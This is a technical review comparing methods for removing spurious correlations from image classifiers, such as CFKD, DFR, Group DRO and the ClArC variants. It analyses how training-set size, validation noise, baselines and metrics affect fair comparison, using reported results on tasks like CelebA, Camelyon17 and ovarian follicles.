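Balancing the largest of these sets would take 76,800 counterexamples, or about 44 days with SCE. Giving 800 counterexamples extra weight would take less time, but a few pictures would then have to represent a whole group, which is the main weakness of reweighting.

### Counterfactuals help only with what they change

The main objection to training on counterfactuals comes from text classification, where people edit sentences so that the correct label changes. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to show how training on these edits can fail.

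In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, the core features vary around yμ_r, and the spurious features vary around yμ_s. Linear regression on unlimited data uses both sets of features because both predict the label. Subtracting 2yμ_r from an example's core features and reversing its label produces a counterfactual with the same spurious features. When every example is combined with its counterfactual, the spurious features no longer predict the label, so the regression gives them no weight. Nobody has to identify the spurious features for this to work.

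The trouble starts when the edits change only some of the core features. The others also stay the same while the label changes, so the regression ignores them along with the spurious ones. Let a be the share of the core features' signal (the squared length of μ_r) that the edits cover. If the core and spurious features are equally strong, with μ_r, μ_s and all variances set to one, the mean squared difference from an ideal model's predictions is

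1/6 without counterfactuals

(1 − a) / (2 × (1 + a)) with them

The counterfactuals therefore do harm when they cover less than half of the core signal. Joshi and He give a higher threshold of about 0.77, but solving the regression from their definitions gives 0.5. Under either threshold, editing only a small part of the core signal is worse than not editing at all.

CFKD's counterexamples work the other way round, because they change the confounder and keep the label. In the same linear model, suppose they miss a share b of the confounders' signal. The error is then

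b / (2 × (2 + b))

This rises from zero when b = 0 to 1/6 when b = 1, so incomplete counterexamples are never worse than none. However, they can make the classifier rely more on a confounder they miss. With b = 0.5, the weight on that confounder rises by a fifth. CFKD partly protects against this because each round starts from the retrained classifier and can uncover whatever it relies on next. The original objection applies more to the versions of CFKD that also add true counterfactuals, since those pictures do change the label.

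Joshi and He found the predicted harm in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one model on 700 ordinary examples and 700 edits that only inserted words. It got 55.0% of test edits involving negation right, while a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples got 69.3%. Training on a wider range of edits improved accuracy on text from a different source.

On that other source, edited data did better than the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that ordinary examples keep adding variety as a dataset grows, while people keep making the same few kinds of edit. A generator that always changes a watermark in the same way could reach a similar limit. But the text experiment compared edits with an equal number of new ordinary examples, whereas CFKD adds its counterexamples to all the real images available, so they can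 help even if they are less useful than new photographs.

Edits can introduce new spurious correlations too. The people who edited the sentences often created contradictions by adding words such as "not". On sentences designed to expose reliance on negation, the model trained on edits scored 49.6%, while the model trained on ordinary data scored 57.5%. Generated pictures might similarly carry faint traces of the diffusion model. If most counterexamples were labeled "blond", a classifier could learn to associate those traces with that label.

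### Augmentation without a teacher

Some methods alter the training images without checking whether the labels still hold. One of them, DiffAug, uses a diffusion model to make random variations of the images. Bender and colleagues tested DiffAug with the same diffusion model they used for CFKD. DiffAug raised AGA from 51.1% to 54.9% on Squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the smile task, but had no effect on hair colour, tissue or follicles. On the smile task, it achieved about 40% of CFKD's improvement, possibly because the random variations sometimes altered the watermark. On the other tasks, CFKD's search for changes that affect the classifier's prediction evidently matters.

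Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, avoid generating pictures altogether. Their method, ICDA, changes an image's features in the last layers of the network. To reduce a spurious link with another class c, it shifts the features by random amounts centred on

λ × α × μ_c

where μ_c is the mean of that class's features, λ is a scale that grows during training, and α measures how closely the image's features point towards class c. The shifted features keep the original label. Images that resemble the wrong class get larger shifts and more copies. Zhou and colleagues then derive a loss that approximates training on infinitely many copies, so the method never has to create any.

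ICDA takes much less compute than generating pictures, but it cannot check what a shift changes. The mean of a class reflects its core features as well as its confounders, so a shift towards "not blond" could include darker hair while the label stays "blond". Most of the shift might be in the right direction when the confounder is strong, but with a weaker one ICDA could make the same kind of mistake as the random teacher.

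It also needs enough data to estimate how features vary within each class. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, this means estimating a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries. The 400 training images per class in the smile task can capture variation in at most 399 of the 512 directions. Majority images also improve this estimate, so its quality depends on the size of the whole class, not just the minority count.

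### Rare classes

A small dataset can also create spurious correlations by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all images, whatever their label. The probability that it has the same value in all n images of a rare class is 2^(1−n). For 8 images this is 1 in 128, so about four out of 512 independent features of this kind would have the same value in all 8. For 100 images, the probability is practically zero. More images of the common class can show that such a feature is uninformative, but Hackstein and Bender found that adding them helped less and less and eventually made training worse.

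CFKD is well suited to these accidental confounders because nobody could label them in advance. Hackstein and Bender tested it on networks pretrained on ImageNet, with an oracle as the teacher and counterfactuals for 1,000 images. The table shows the improvement in F1 over training with equal numbers of images from each class in every batch. F1 combines the share of rare-class predictions that are correct with the share of rare-class images that the classifier identifies.

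| Rare-class images | Common-class images | Smile | Gender | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +12.0 | +8.0 | +4.2 |
| 100 | 3,000 | +7.1 | +4.8 | +4.7 |
| 200 | 2,000 | +3.0 | +3.7 | +0.9 |
| 200 | 6,000 | +1.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 |

Doubling the whole dataset, from the first row to the third, reduced CFKD's advantage on all three tasks. The better baseline left less room for improvement, but on the smile task CFKD also removed a smaller share of the baseline's shortfall from a perfect score, falling from 54% with 100 rare-class images to 20% with 200.

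## How can small, medium and large training sets be compared fairly?

Hackstein and Bender doubled a dataset while keeping the ratio of its two classes fixed. Experiments on spurious correlations can likewise keep the proportions of the four groups fixed as the dataset grows. Bender and colleagues drew subsets of several sizes from the Squares and smile tasks and held the correlation at 0.96. In a separate experiment, they held the size at 1,000 images and varied the correlation.

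A complete experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Draw training sets of several sizes from one dataset, with the same group proportions in each. If every set contains the smaller ones, fewer chance differences separate them.
2. Apply ordinary training and every correction method to the same images.
3. Test all the classifiers on one large set of new images, with equally many from each group.
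4. Repeat with other subsets and other random starting weights.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses the companion design, which varies only the correlation. Each training set has 2,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. One object is the label and another is the confounder, and each appears in half of the photographs. Of the photographs with the confounder, between 2.5% and 97.5% also contain the labelled object, which gives correlations from −0.95 to 0.95. At either extreme, two of the four groups have 25 photographs each, compared with 500 at zero correlation. Changing the correlation therefore also changes the minority count, and either could lower accuracy.

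The test set has to be large to detect small differences between methods. In the smile task, each group has 4,850 test images, so a group accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 0.7 points. The smallest group in the hair-colour task has 165 test images, which raises the standard error to 3.6 points at the same accuracy. The follicle task sets aside a tenth of its 1,507 images for testing, and four of the five correction methods tied there at a worst-group accuracy of exactly 66.7%.

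A large test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports averages over 100 runs on synthetic data. For a reweighting method, the standard error of the average worst-group accuracy was 0.22 points at a correlation setting of 0.5 and 0.53 points at 0.9. The standard deviation between runs was therefore about 2 points at 0.5 and 5 points at 0.9. At the stronger correlation, a five-point difference between two methods would be weak evidence that one is better if each had been trained only once.

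Delzer and Bender trained one uncorrected network per task and applied every correction to it, so all methods had the same starting point. However, the results don't show how much they would have changed with a different starting network. On the tissue task, Delzer and Bender report an AGA of 63.2% for DFR, while Bender and colleagues report 71.9%, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3% in both studies.

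### Different datasets are a poor substitute

Comparing published results from datasets of different sizes can mislead, although it would be quicker. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides an example. It introduces SpuCoAnimals, which has 42,000 training photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The confounder is the background, which is land or water for the birds and indoor or outdoor for the dogs. Each minority group has 500 images, about nine times as many as the smallest group in Waterbirds.

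Networks trained from random weights on group-balanced batches reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of about 51% on Waterbirds and at best 49% on SpuCoAnimals. These scores are similar, but random guessing would get 50% on Waterbirds, which has two labels, and only 25% on SpuCoAnimals, which has four. The networks had therefore learned something useful about the animals in SpuCoAnimals, the larger dataset, but almost nothing about the birds in Waterbirds.

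Validation sets differ between datasets too. *Discover and Cure* (2023) describes a version of MetaShift with 1,123 training photographs, about the size of the smile task. The training photographs show cats on sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, so they include no minority images. The validation set has 34 cats and 47 dogs near shelves, the same background as in the test set. Choosing a good model is much easier with those 81 photographs than with validation images that share the training correlation.

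*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. So if a method does better than others on a small dataset but worse on a large one, size is only one of several possible reasons.

### What else changes with size

Enlarging a single dataset avoids these problems but introduces others. One is that training takes more steps if the number of passes through the data stays fixed. With batches of 100 images, 300 passes take 2,400 steps for 800 images and 240,000 steps for 80,000. With the larger set, the network therefore has more examples of a core feature that is slow to learn, and also more time to learn it.

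The alternative is to fix the number of steps. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022), a study of random image alterations, used 60,000 steps by default. With batches of 100, that would mean 7,500 passes through 800 images but only 75 through 80,000, so a network would have far more opportunity to memorise the smaller set. Training until the validation score stops improving avoids both extremes, if the score is reliable.

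Methods also train for different lengths of time. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, Group DRO often needed several hundred, and sometimes more than a thousand, extra passes through the data after the original training, while CFKD used at most 20. Ordinary training should continue for just as long as the method it is compared with, to rule out longer training as the cause of an improvement.

A fair comparison also needs a well-trained baseline. On Waterbirds with pretrained networks, Joshi and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 65.7% to 80.1% by adding random image alterations and early stopping. This cut the advantage of Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, from 17.4 points to 3.0. Such alterations tend to help small datasets most, so leaving them out of the baseline could exaggerate how much a correction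 method's advantage depends on dataset size.

CFKD's counterfactual generator depends on the data it is trained on. Delzer and Bender trained theirs on the same small, confounded set as the classifier. Retraining the generator at each size is closer to practice, but improvements then come partly from better counterfactuals. Using one generator trained on the largest set isolates the effect of the classifier's own training images, but it gives the classifier with the smallest set counterfactuals that someone with only that set could not generate.

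DFR has a similar problem because it should preferably fit its new last layer on held-out images. Delzer and Bender gave it none, because reserving some would have left every method with fewer minority images, and supplying extra ones would have favoured DFR. They acknowledge that this probably weakened it. Halving a minority group of 8 leaves 4 images for training and 4 for fitting the last layer, while halving a group of 800 leaves 400 for each. DFR could therefore improve with training-set size simply because enough images remain for training after some are held back.

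### Choosing a model with two minority images

The most serious of these problems is the validation set. If a group has m validation images and the network's true accuracy on it is q, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/m)

With a 98/2 split and a fifth of the data for validation, this gives:

| Dataset size | Validation images per minority group | Measured accuracy can be | Standard error at a true accuracy of 70% |
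|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0, 50 or 100% | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 20 | any multiple of 5% | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 200 | any multiple of 0.5% | 3 points |

At the smallest size, each minority group has only two validation images, so a single minority image changes validation AGA by 12.5 points. The uncorrected tissue network got 198 of its 200 validation images right. It got both images wrong in one minority group but happened to get both right in the other, so its validation AGA was 75.0%, compared with a test AGA of 55.3%.

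Searching over many settings makes this worse, because each added setting is another chance for a poor network to score well by luck. Suppose a network is right on half of all minority images. It gets all four validation images right with probability 1/16, but among 20 independent settings this poor, the chance that at least one does so is about 72%. A much better network, right on 90% of minority images, misses at least one of the four 34% of the time and can then lose to a poor network that got all four right. With 20 validation images per minority group, the chance that any of the 20 poor settings scores at least 70% across the two groups is only 15%.

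The 72% is only a rough guide, because real settings start from the same network and are tested on the same four images, so their results are not independent. But it suggests that methods with more settings are more likely to produce a lucky result. Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of weight decay for Group DRO, which by the same calculation gives a 28% chance of a lucky result. Their search for P-ClArC covered 13 positions in the network, two classes, two kinds of direction and three ways of summarising activations, or up to 156 combinations. They think Group DRO's smaller search helps explain why its results were more consistent.

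They also plotted validation AGA against test AGA. In the lopsided hair-colour task, the best position for P-ClArC was 1 on the validation set but 6 on the test set, so the search chose the wrong one. For RR-ClArC, they tested the 20 settings with the highest validation AGA. On symmetric Squares, validation AGA was always higher than test AGA but mostly followed the same trend, and choosing by it worked reasonably well.

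On the smile task, SpRAy's inferred group labels were good enough for correcting the network but not for identifying which correction had worked. The top 20 settings varied widely in test AGA, and validation AGA did not show which were good. The chosen setting reached a test AGA of 57.0%, while the one ranked twelfth would have come close to the 68.7% that RR-ClArC achieved with true labels.

The follicle task has more minority images, but its smallest group still has at most 24 validation images, so the standard error of that group's measured accuracy is at least 9 points if the true accuracy is 70%. P-ClArC's chosen setting had a test AGA of 76.6%, and changing only how it computed the confounder's direction would have raised this to 81.1%. With SpRAy's labels, choosing an RR-ClArC setting by validation AGA was practically the same as choosing one at random.

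A study of training-set size can choose its validation set in two ways. It can use the same large, balanced validation set at every size, which isolates the effect of the training images but assumes data that someone with 1,000 images doesn't have. Or it can let the validation set grow with the training set, which shows what a user would get but combines the effects of better training and better model selection. Doing both would separate these effects. At the smallest size, cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the validation set, would also help. All 10 images in a minority group would then be used for validation, which reduces the standard error from 32 points to 14 but takes five times the computation.

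CFKD selects its model by feedback accuracy, which uses counterfactuals of all 200 validation images. This selection rule is more stable than those of the other methods, which could explain some of CFKD's lead at 1,000 images. That part of the lead should shrink as the other methods get more validation images, even if the corrections themselves work no differently.

### Controlling for added images

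CFKD also trains on more images than the other methods. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals per image, so a set of 800 could grow to as many as 4,000. A study can cut the enlarged set back to its original size to test whether the content of the added examples matters or just their number.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, did this with 1,707 film reviews. They replaced words such as "boring" with their opposites and reversed the review's label, so that incidental words like "movie" would no longer predict it. They then tested the classifiers on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. These are the accuracies with all the added reviews and after cutting the combined set to its original size:

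| Added reviews | Reversed reviews, all data | Reversed reviews, equal size | Ordinary reviews, all data | Ordinary reviews, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 61.5% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Automatic, words found by the method | 74.4% | 71.3% | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| Automatic, words chosen by people | 85.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 70.1% |
| Edited by people | 86.9% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 80.7% |

At equal size, the added reviews kept 71% to 92% of their benefit on reversed reviews, so most of that benefit came from their content. Several of the changes due to size exceed 4 points here, although Wang and Culotta put them below that and describe the effect as minor. On ordinary reviews, the automatic edits reduced performance by up to 9.4 points more at equal size, probably because the smaller set contains fewer real reviews.

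An equal-size control tests whether generated images are as useful as real ones, one for one. This is stricter than necessary for judging a method in practice, because nobody has to discard real images to make room for generated ones. The result can depend on the test set. Geiping and colleagues replaced every photograph in a training set with one randomly altered copy. This lowered accuracy on photographs from the same source, but raised it on a slightly different collection when the training set had more than 75,000 images.

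### Measuring an advantage near the ceiling

Even with all these controls, an advantage in percentage points can mislead. A method cannot beat a baseline of 95% by more than 5 points, however good it is. Gain, the share of the baseline's errors that a method removes, allows for this:

(method − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

On the smile task, for example, CFKD raised AGA by 28.3 points in the symmetric version and 27.2 points in the lopsided one. The lopsided version had a higher baseline, so the smaller gain removed a larger share of the errors, 67% compared with 58%.

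This measure understates improvement when some test labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong, accuracy can reach only about 95% in practice, so going from 90% to 94% removes 80% of the errors that any method could remove, but the measure gives 40%. The measure also magnifies noise at large training-set sizes. A one-point error in the method's accuracy changes the share by 2 points when the baseline is 50% and by 50 points when the baseline is 98%.

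Another option is to express the advantage in images. Geiping and colleagues ask how many more real images ordinary training would need to match a method trained on n images:

extra images = r⁻¹(accuracy of the method at n) − n

Here r is the accuracy of ordinary training as a function of the number of images, n, and its inverse, r⁻¹, gives the number of images ordinary training needs to reach a given accuracy. The curve is fitted with a power law, a × n^(−c) + b.

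Suppose that ordinary training's error halves with every tenfold increase in data, and that a method always removes 60% of it:

| Training images | Ordinary training | With the method | Advantage | Images ordinary training would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 210,000 |
| 100,000 | 87.5% | 95% | 7.5 points | 2.1 million |

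The method's advantage in percentage points falls by three quarters as the training set grows, yet at every size the method reduces error as much as using 21 times as much data would. In general, if the error falls towards zero as n^(−c), where n is the training-set size, removing a share s of the error has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by (1 − s)^(−1/c).

Real methods may not follow this pattern. Geiping and colleagues found that applying a varied mix of random alterations to a set of 50,000 photographs helped about as much as adding 100,000 more. This benefit shrank quickly as the set grew, because some altered pictures were unlike real ones. Simple mirror images helped less at first but remained useful for longer as the set grew.

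The measure fails when accuracy from ordinary training levels off below the method's accuracy. This happened when Geiping and colleagues tested on photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, where the strongest alterations to the training photographs raised accuracy more than any number of extra ordinary photographs could. It would also happen whenever the confounder predicts the label better than the core feature does.

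The number of extra images ordinary training would need to match a method depends partly on which images are added. Reaching a given minority count takes far fewer images if all of them come from the minority groups. A method that appears to replace thousands of extra images may therefore replace only a few hundred for someone who knows the confounder and can look for images that break the correlation.

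## Which methods do best with about a thousand images?

In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the main one at this size, CFKD had the highest AGA in six of nine cases, and RR-ClArC was usually second. However, almost every score comes from a single training run, and a network trained on unbiased data helped CFKD.

### Five tasks, nine cases

| Task | What the classifier must tell apart | Confounder | Test images |
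|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark and bright red squares | Brightness of the background | 1,600 |
| Smile (CelebA Smiling) | Smiling and unsmiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 19,400 |
| Hair colour (CelebA Blond) | Blond and other hair | Gender | 20,260 |
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | Breast cancer metastases and healthy tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 6,800 |
| Follicles | Growing and primordial ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | About 150 |

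The first four tasks each have 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group has 8 training and 2 validation images. Each task comes in a symmetric and a lopsided version, and the follicles bring the total to nine cases.

In Squares, the small square is placed at random and the pictures contain some noise. The tissue images come from two hospitals, and those from one are pinker while those from the other are more purple. Color could become correlated with cancer in this way if one hospital mainly screened healthy people and the other mainly treated cancer. Delzer and Bender did not alter the follicle data, which contain 776 small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones.

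For each case they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and applied all five corrections to it. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced images, and Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group does worst. P-ClArC removes the confounder's direction from the activations, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. CFKD adds counterexamples. These are the AGAs on test images, in per cent:

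| Case | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | **94.5** |
| Squares, lopsided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | **92.4** | 91.5 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** |
| Smile, lopsided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | **86.6** |
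| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** |
| Hair colour, lopsided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | **87.2** |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 |
| Tissue, lopsided | 75.4 | **81.8** | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Average of the nine | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | **84.1** |

On average, CFKD scored 19 points higher than ordinary training, RR-ClArC 14 points higher and DFR only 4 points higher. CFKD stands out most on hair colour, where it raised AGA by 6.4 points in the symmetric version and 11.0 in the lopsided one, while no other method raised it by more than 2.4. Gender affects many parts of a face, so a single direction in the activations may capture it poorly, and there are only eight blond men to learn from.

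Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer in both CFKD and DFR, which makes comparing them especially informative. On symmetric Squares, DFR raised AGA by 1 point and CFKD raised it by 43. The earlier layers must therefore have encoded the brightness of the small square, even though the uncorrected network almost ignored it. The difference in training images is the more likely cause of the gap, since DFR had 32 that the network had already fitted, while CFKD could add up to 3,200 new ones. Delzer and Bender suggest instead that DFR does badly on simple tasks because retraining the last layer may not be enough to separate simple features, but CFKD's score counts against that explanation.

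Images in the Squares dataset differ mainly in two brightness values, so the researchers could plot how each corrected network classified every combination. On the symmetric version, Group DRO had an irregular decision boundary and classified about half of the minority images correctly, but it misclassified some majority images. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the minority groups without such errors. CFKD's boundary was smooth and close to the ideal one, which depends only on the small square's brightness.

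### The worst group

CFKD's lead is smaller on WGA. It has the highest WGA in four cases, RR-ClArC in three, and DFR and Group DRO in one each. The order changes most in these cases:

| Case | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | **55.8** | 52.1 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | **68.7** | 45.9 |
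| Tissue, lopsided | 42.1 | 60.5 | **75.6** | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Average of all nine | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | **63.4** |

On the symmetric tissue task, CFKD trails RR-ClArC by less than 3 points on AGA but by 23 points on WGA. Group DRO's average WGA is about the same as P-ClArC's, but its average AGA is 4 points lower. Delzer and Bender chose these methods' settings by AGA, so choosing them by WGA might have changed the order again.

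On the lopsided tissue task, CFKD did not improve AGA and lowered WGA by 6 points. Its counterfactuals looked plausible, some changing the cells and others the colour, but judging whether they are realistic takes expertise in pathology. The researchers tried several settings without finding the cause, and a full search would have taken too much computation. At the speed Bender and colleagues measured for the same generator in 2026, the 4,000 counterfactuals for one case would take roughly 56 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

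RR-ClArC failed on this task too, but P-ClArC raised AGA to 81.5% using the same kind of direction. The network's activations therefore contained a usable direction for the colour cast, and RR-ClArC's failure may have come from its settings. Only P-ClArC and Group DRO raised AGA in all nine cases. Both are also much faster than CFKD. P-ClArC usually needed a minute or two of fine-tuning, and Group DRO never took more than two hours.

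### When nobody has labelled the groups

All these methods except CFKD used the true group labels. Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with labels inferred by SpRAy, which groups images by the network's heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases. The table shows the average AGA over those five cases and over all nine. For the other four, the nine-case average uses the uncorrected network, on the assumption that someone without usable labels would keep it.

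| Method | Five cases, true labels | Five cases, SpRAy labels | All nine cases, SpRAy labels where usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 84.1% |

CFKD's average lead over RR-ClArC across the nine cases was 5 points with true labels and 13 points without them. The larger lead is probably closer to what a user would find, if their teacher is as reliable as the one in these experiments.

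RR-ClArC had the largest individual drops. Its AGA fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smile task and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, which is lower than with no correction. But on symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. The inferred labels there were almost identical to the true ones, so better labels cannot explain the rise, which probably came from a different choice of settings.

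### How precise the scores are

Bender and colleagues published a table of AGAs for the same five tasks in October 2025, with 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 in the first four. These settings match the symmetric versions in the 2026 study. The two tables have 30 scores in common, and 24 of them are identical to the first decimal place. The later table therefore seems to repeat most of the earlier results and adds little evidence that they would come out the same in a new run. Six scores differ:

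| Method and task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, smile | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| DFR, hair colour | 77.5% | 73.1% |
| DFR, tissue | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| DFR, follicles | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Ordinary training, follicles | 65.9% | 72.5% |
| RR-ClArC, Squares | 78.6% | 79.6% |

The 2026 figure for RR-ClArC is an average over three settings that tied on the validation set, which may explain why it differs slightly from the 2025 figure. Neither paper explains the other differences. Delzer and Bender write that DFR beat Group DRO in only three cases. The symmetric smile task is not one of them, but their table shows DFR ahead there. The 2025 DFR score would be consistent with the text, so they may have rerun DFR after writing it.

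Some conclusions depend on whether the 2025 or 2026 scores are right. On hair colour, CFKD stands out in the 2026 scores, but DFR comes within 1.6 points of it in the 2025 scores. On the follicles, DFR is second in 2026 but behind the other four methods in 2025. CFKD scores 83.9% on the follicles in both tables, but its advantage over ordinary training is 18.0 points in one and 11.4 in the other.

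DFR's scores for the five tasks changed by 5.4 points on average, which is a rough guide to how large a difference must be to mean much. CFKD's lead over the next best method is larger than that on symmetric Squares, both versions of the smile task and lopsided hair colour, but smaller on symmetric hair colour and the follicles. RR-ClArC or DFR leads in the other three cases, always by less than 3 points.

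The follicle result is particularly uncertain. CFKD leads DFR by 1.2 points of AGA, but the smallest group has at most 24 test images, so changing the prediction for one of them shifts AGA by at least 1 point.

CFKD's result on Squares is much more reliable. In the 2026 experiments by Bender and colleagues, its average gain was 90.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point over the four random seeds. Delzer and Bender's scores imply a gain of 88.8%. They say their results show practical trends, not an absolute ranking, and warn that another type of network might have given different results.

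### Did the methods have equal information?

Bender and colleagues argue that their 2025 comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because it had no group labels, while the other methods had perfect ones. Those methods used the labels both to correct the network and to choose among settings.

But CFKD's teacher arguably provided more useful information than the group labels did. The teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and it in effect labelled the core feature in up to 4,000 new pictures per case. Group labels show which 16 of the 800 training images contradict the confounder, but they add no further examples of, say, blond men.

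Other work suggests that such a teacher is valuable even without counterfactuals. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method in which a teacher network learns from a small, carefully selected dataset and a second network learns to imitate its intermediate layers. The method remained about equally effective as the confounder became more common, while most methods in the comparison, which included Group DRO, became less effective. Part of CFKD's lead could likewise come from the teacher's knowledge rather than the search for counterexamples. Training on random variations of the training images, labeled by the teacher, could test this, but neither of the two CFKD comparisons does so.

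In practice an expert would replace the network, perhaps using a web page like the one Bender and colleagues built for the first version of CFKD. Most people could judge smiles reliably. Judging tissue would require a pathologist, and even a pathologist might struggle with generated images.

Bender and colleagues found that when the confounder was uncorrelated with the label, RR-ClArC, which has no teacher, improved about as much as CFKD after an extensive search over RR-ClArC's settings. Extra fine-tuning and a wide choice of settings can evidently help by themselves, so CFKD's improvement in this case may not come from its teacher alone.

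The setup also put the two reweighting methods at a disadvantage. DFR had no held-out images, and Delzer and Bender continued to train the old last layer, without a penalty on its weights, instead of fitting a new one. In most cases this layer already classified all 32 balanced images correctly, so training had almost no errors to correct. On the follicles, the layer initially classified only 81.6% of the 372 balanced images correctly, and DFR raised AGA by 10 points. Starting with a new layer might have helped in the other cases, but it would not have made up for having only 8 images per group.

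Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that was already trained, so its scores may understate how well it works when used as usual.

CFKD was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran it for only one round and mostly with standard settings, while they searched widely for the best P-ClArC and RR-ClArC settings. However, Bender had also helped develop CFKD's counterfactual generator and had tested it on Squares and the smile task, so the standard settings were already known to work there.

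Delzer and Bender are also the first two authors of the 2025 CFKD paper, and Bender is the first author of the original 2023 paper. Their 2026 study is therefore a reproducibility study of the other four methods but not an independent test of CFKD. Christopher Anders, a co-author of the original CFKD paper, also co-wrote the papers that introduced P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. So the three methods with the highest average AGAs are all linked to the same circle of researchers, while DFR and Group DRO come from elsewhere. People usually know best how to get good results from their own methods, although these links do not make the scores wrong.

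### Evidence from other laboratories

Other groups have tested parts of this comparison, but none of the studies below repeats it at a thousand images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) supports using generated images. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the view from which the X-ray was taken. Adding generated counterfactuals to the training set made classifiers rely less on the view without making them worse at detecting the fluid. The benefit did not come simply from having more images, because the study compared counterfactuals with repeated images and with ordinary random alterations, and doubled the training set in each case. But the study also used generated X-rays to measure reliance on the view, which could favour classifiers trained on similar images.

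Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, got much better results from rebalancing than Delzer and Bender did. Müller and Berens drew their training sets from much larger collections of about 100,000 chest X-rays and 60,000 retinal scans, and made the confounder match the label in 95% of the images. The confounder was the patient's sex for the X-rays and an artificial noise pattern for the scans.

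They tested rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups, and four methods meant to keep the confounder out of the features used for the diagnosis, each with and without rebalancing. The most consistent results came from combining rebalancing with a method based on distance correlation. This method divides the network's features into a part for the diagnosis and a part for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two. On test images with the correlation reversed, they measured how often the classifier ranked a diseased case above a healthy one, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five training runs for rebalancing and distance correlation, separately and together:

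| Correction | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 ± 4% | 74 ± 15% |
| Repeating rare images | 84 ± 5% | 90 ± 9% |
| Distance correlation | 49 ± 9% | 88 ± 5% |
| Both | 85 ± 4% | 98 ± 0% |

On the X-rays, repeating rare images did almost as well as the combination. A method that penalises mutual information, another measure of dependence, reached 85% on the X-rays and 97% on the retinal scans without rebalancing. The medical networks were ResNet-18s with random starting weights, as in Delzer and Bender's study, so pretraining does not explain the better results. Having more minority images could explain them, but the tasks, scores and correlation strengths also differ. The large spread on the retinal scans also shows how misleading a single training run can be.

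In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) show that how researchers choose the baseline can matter more than the correction. They cut microscope images into patches and trained a network to detect tumour in them. The confounder was the amount of tissue, since tumour patches usually contain more of it. Their correction, GERNE, computes one training step from a batch with the usual group proportions and another from a more balanced batch. It then moves the network further in the direction from the first step to the second.

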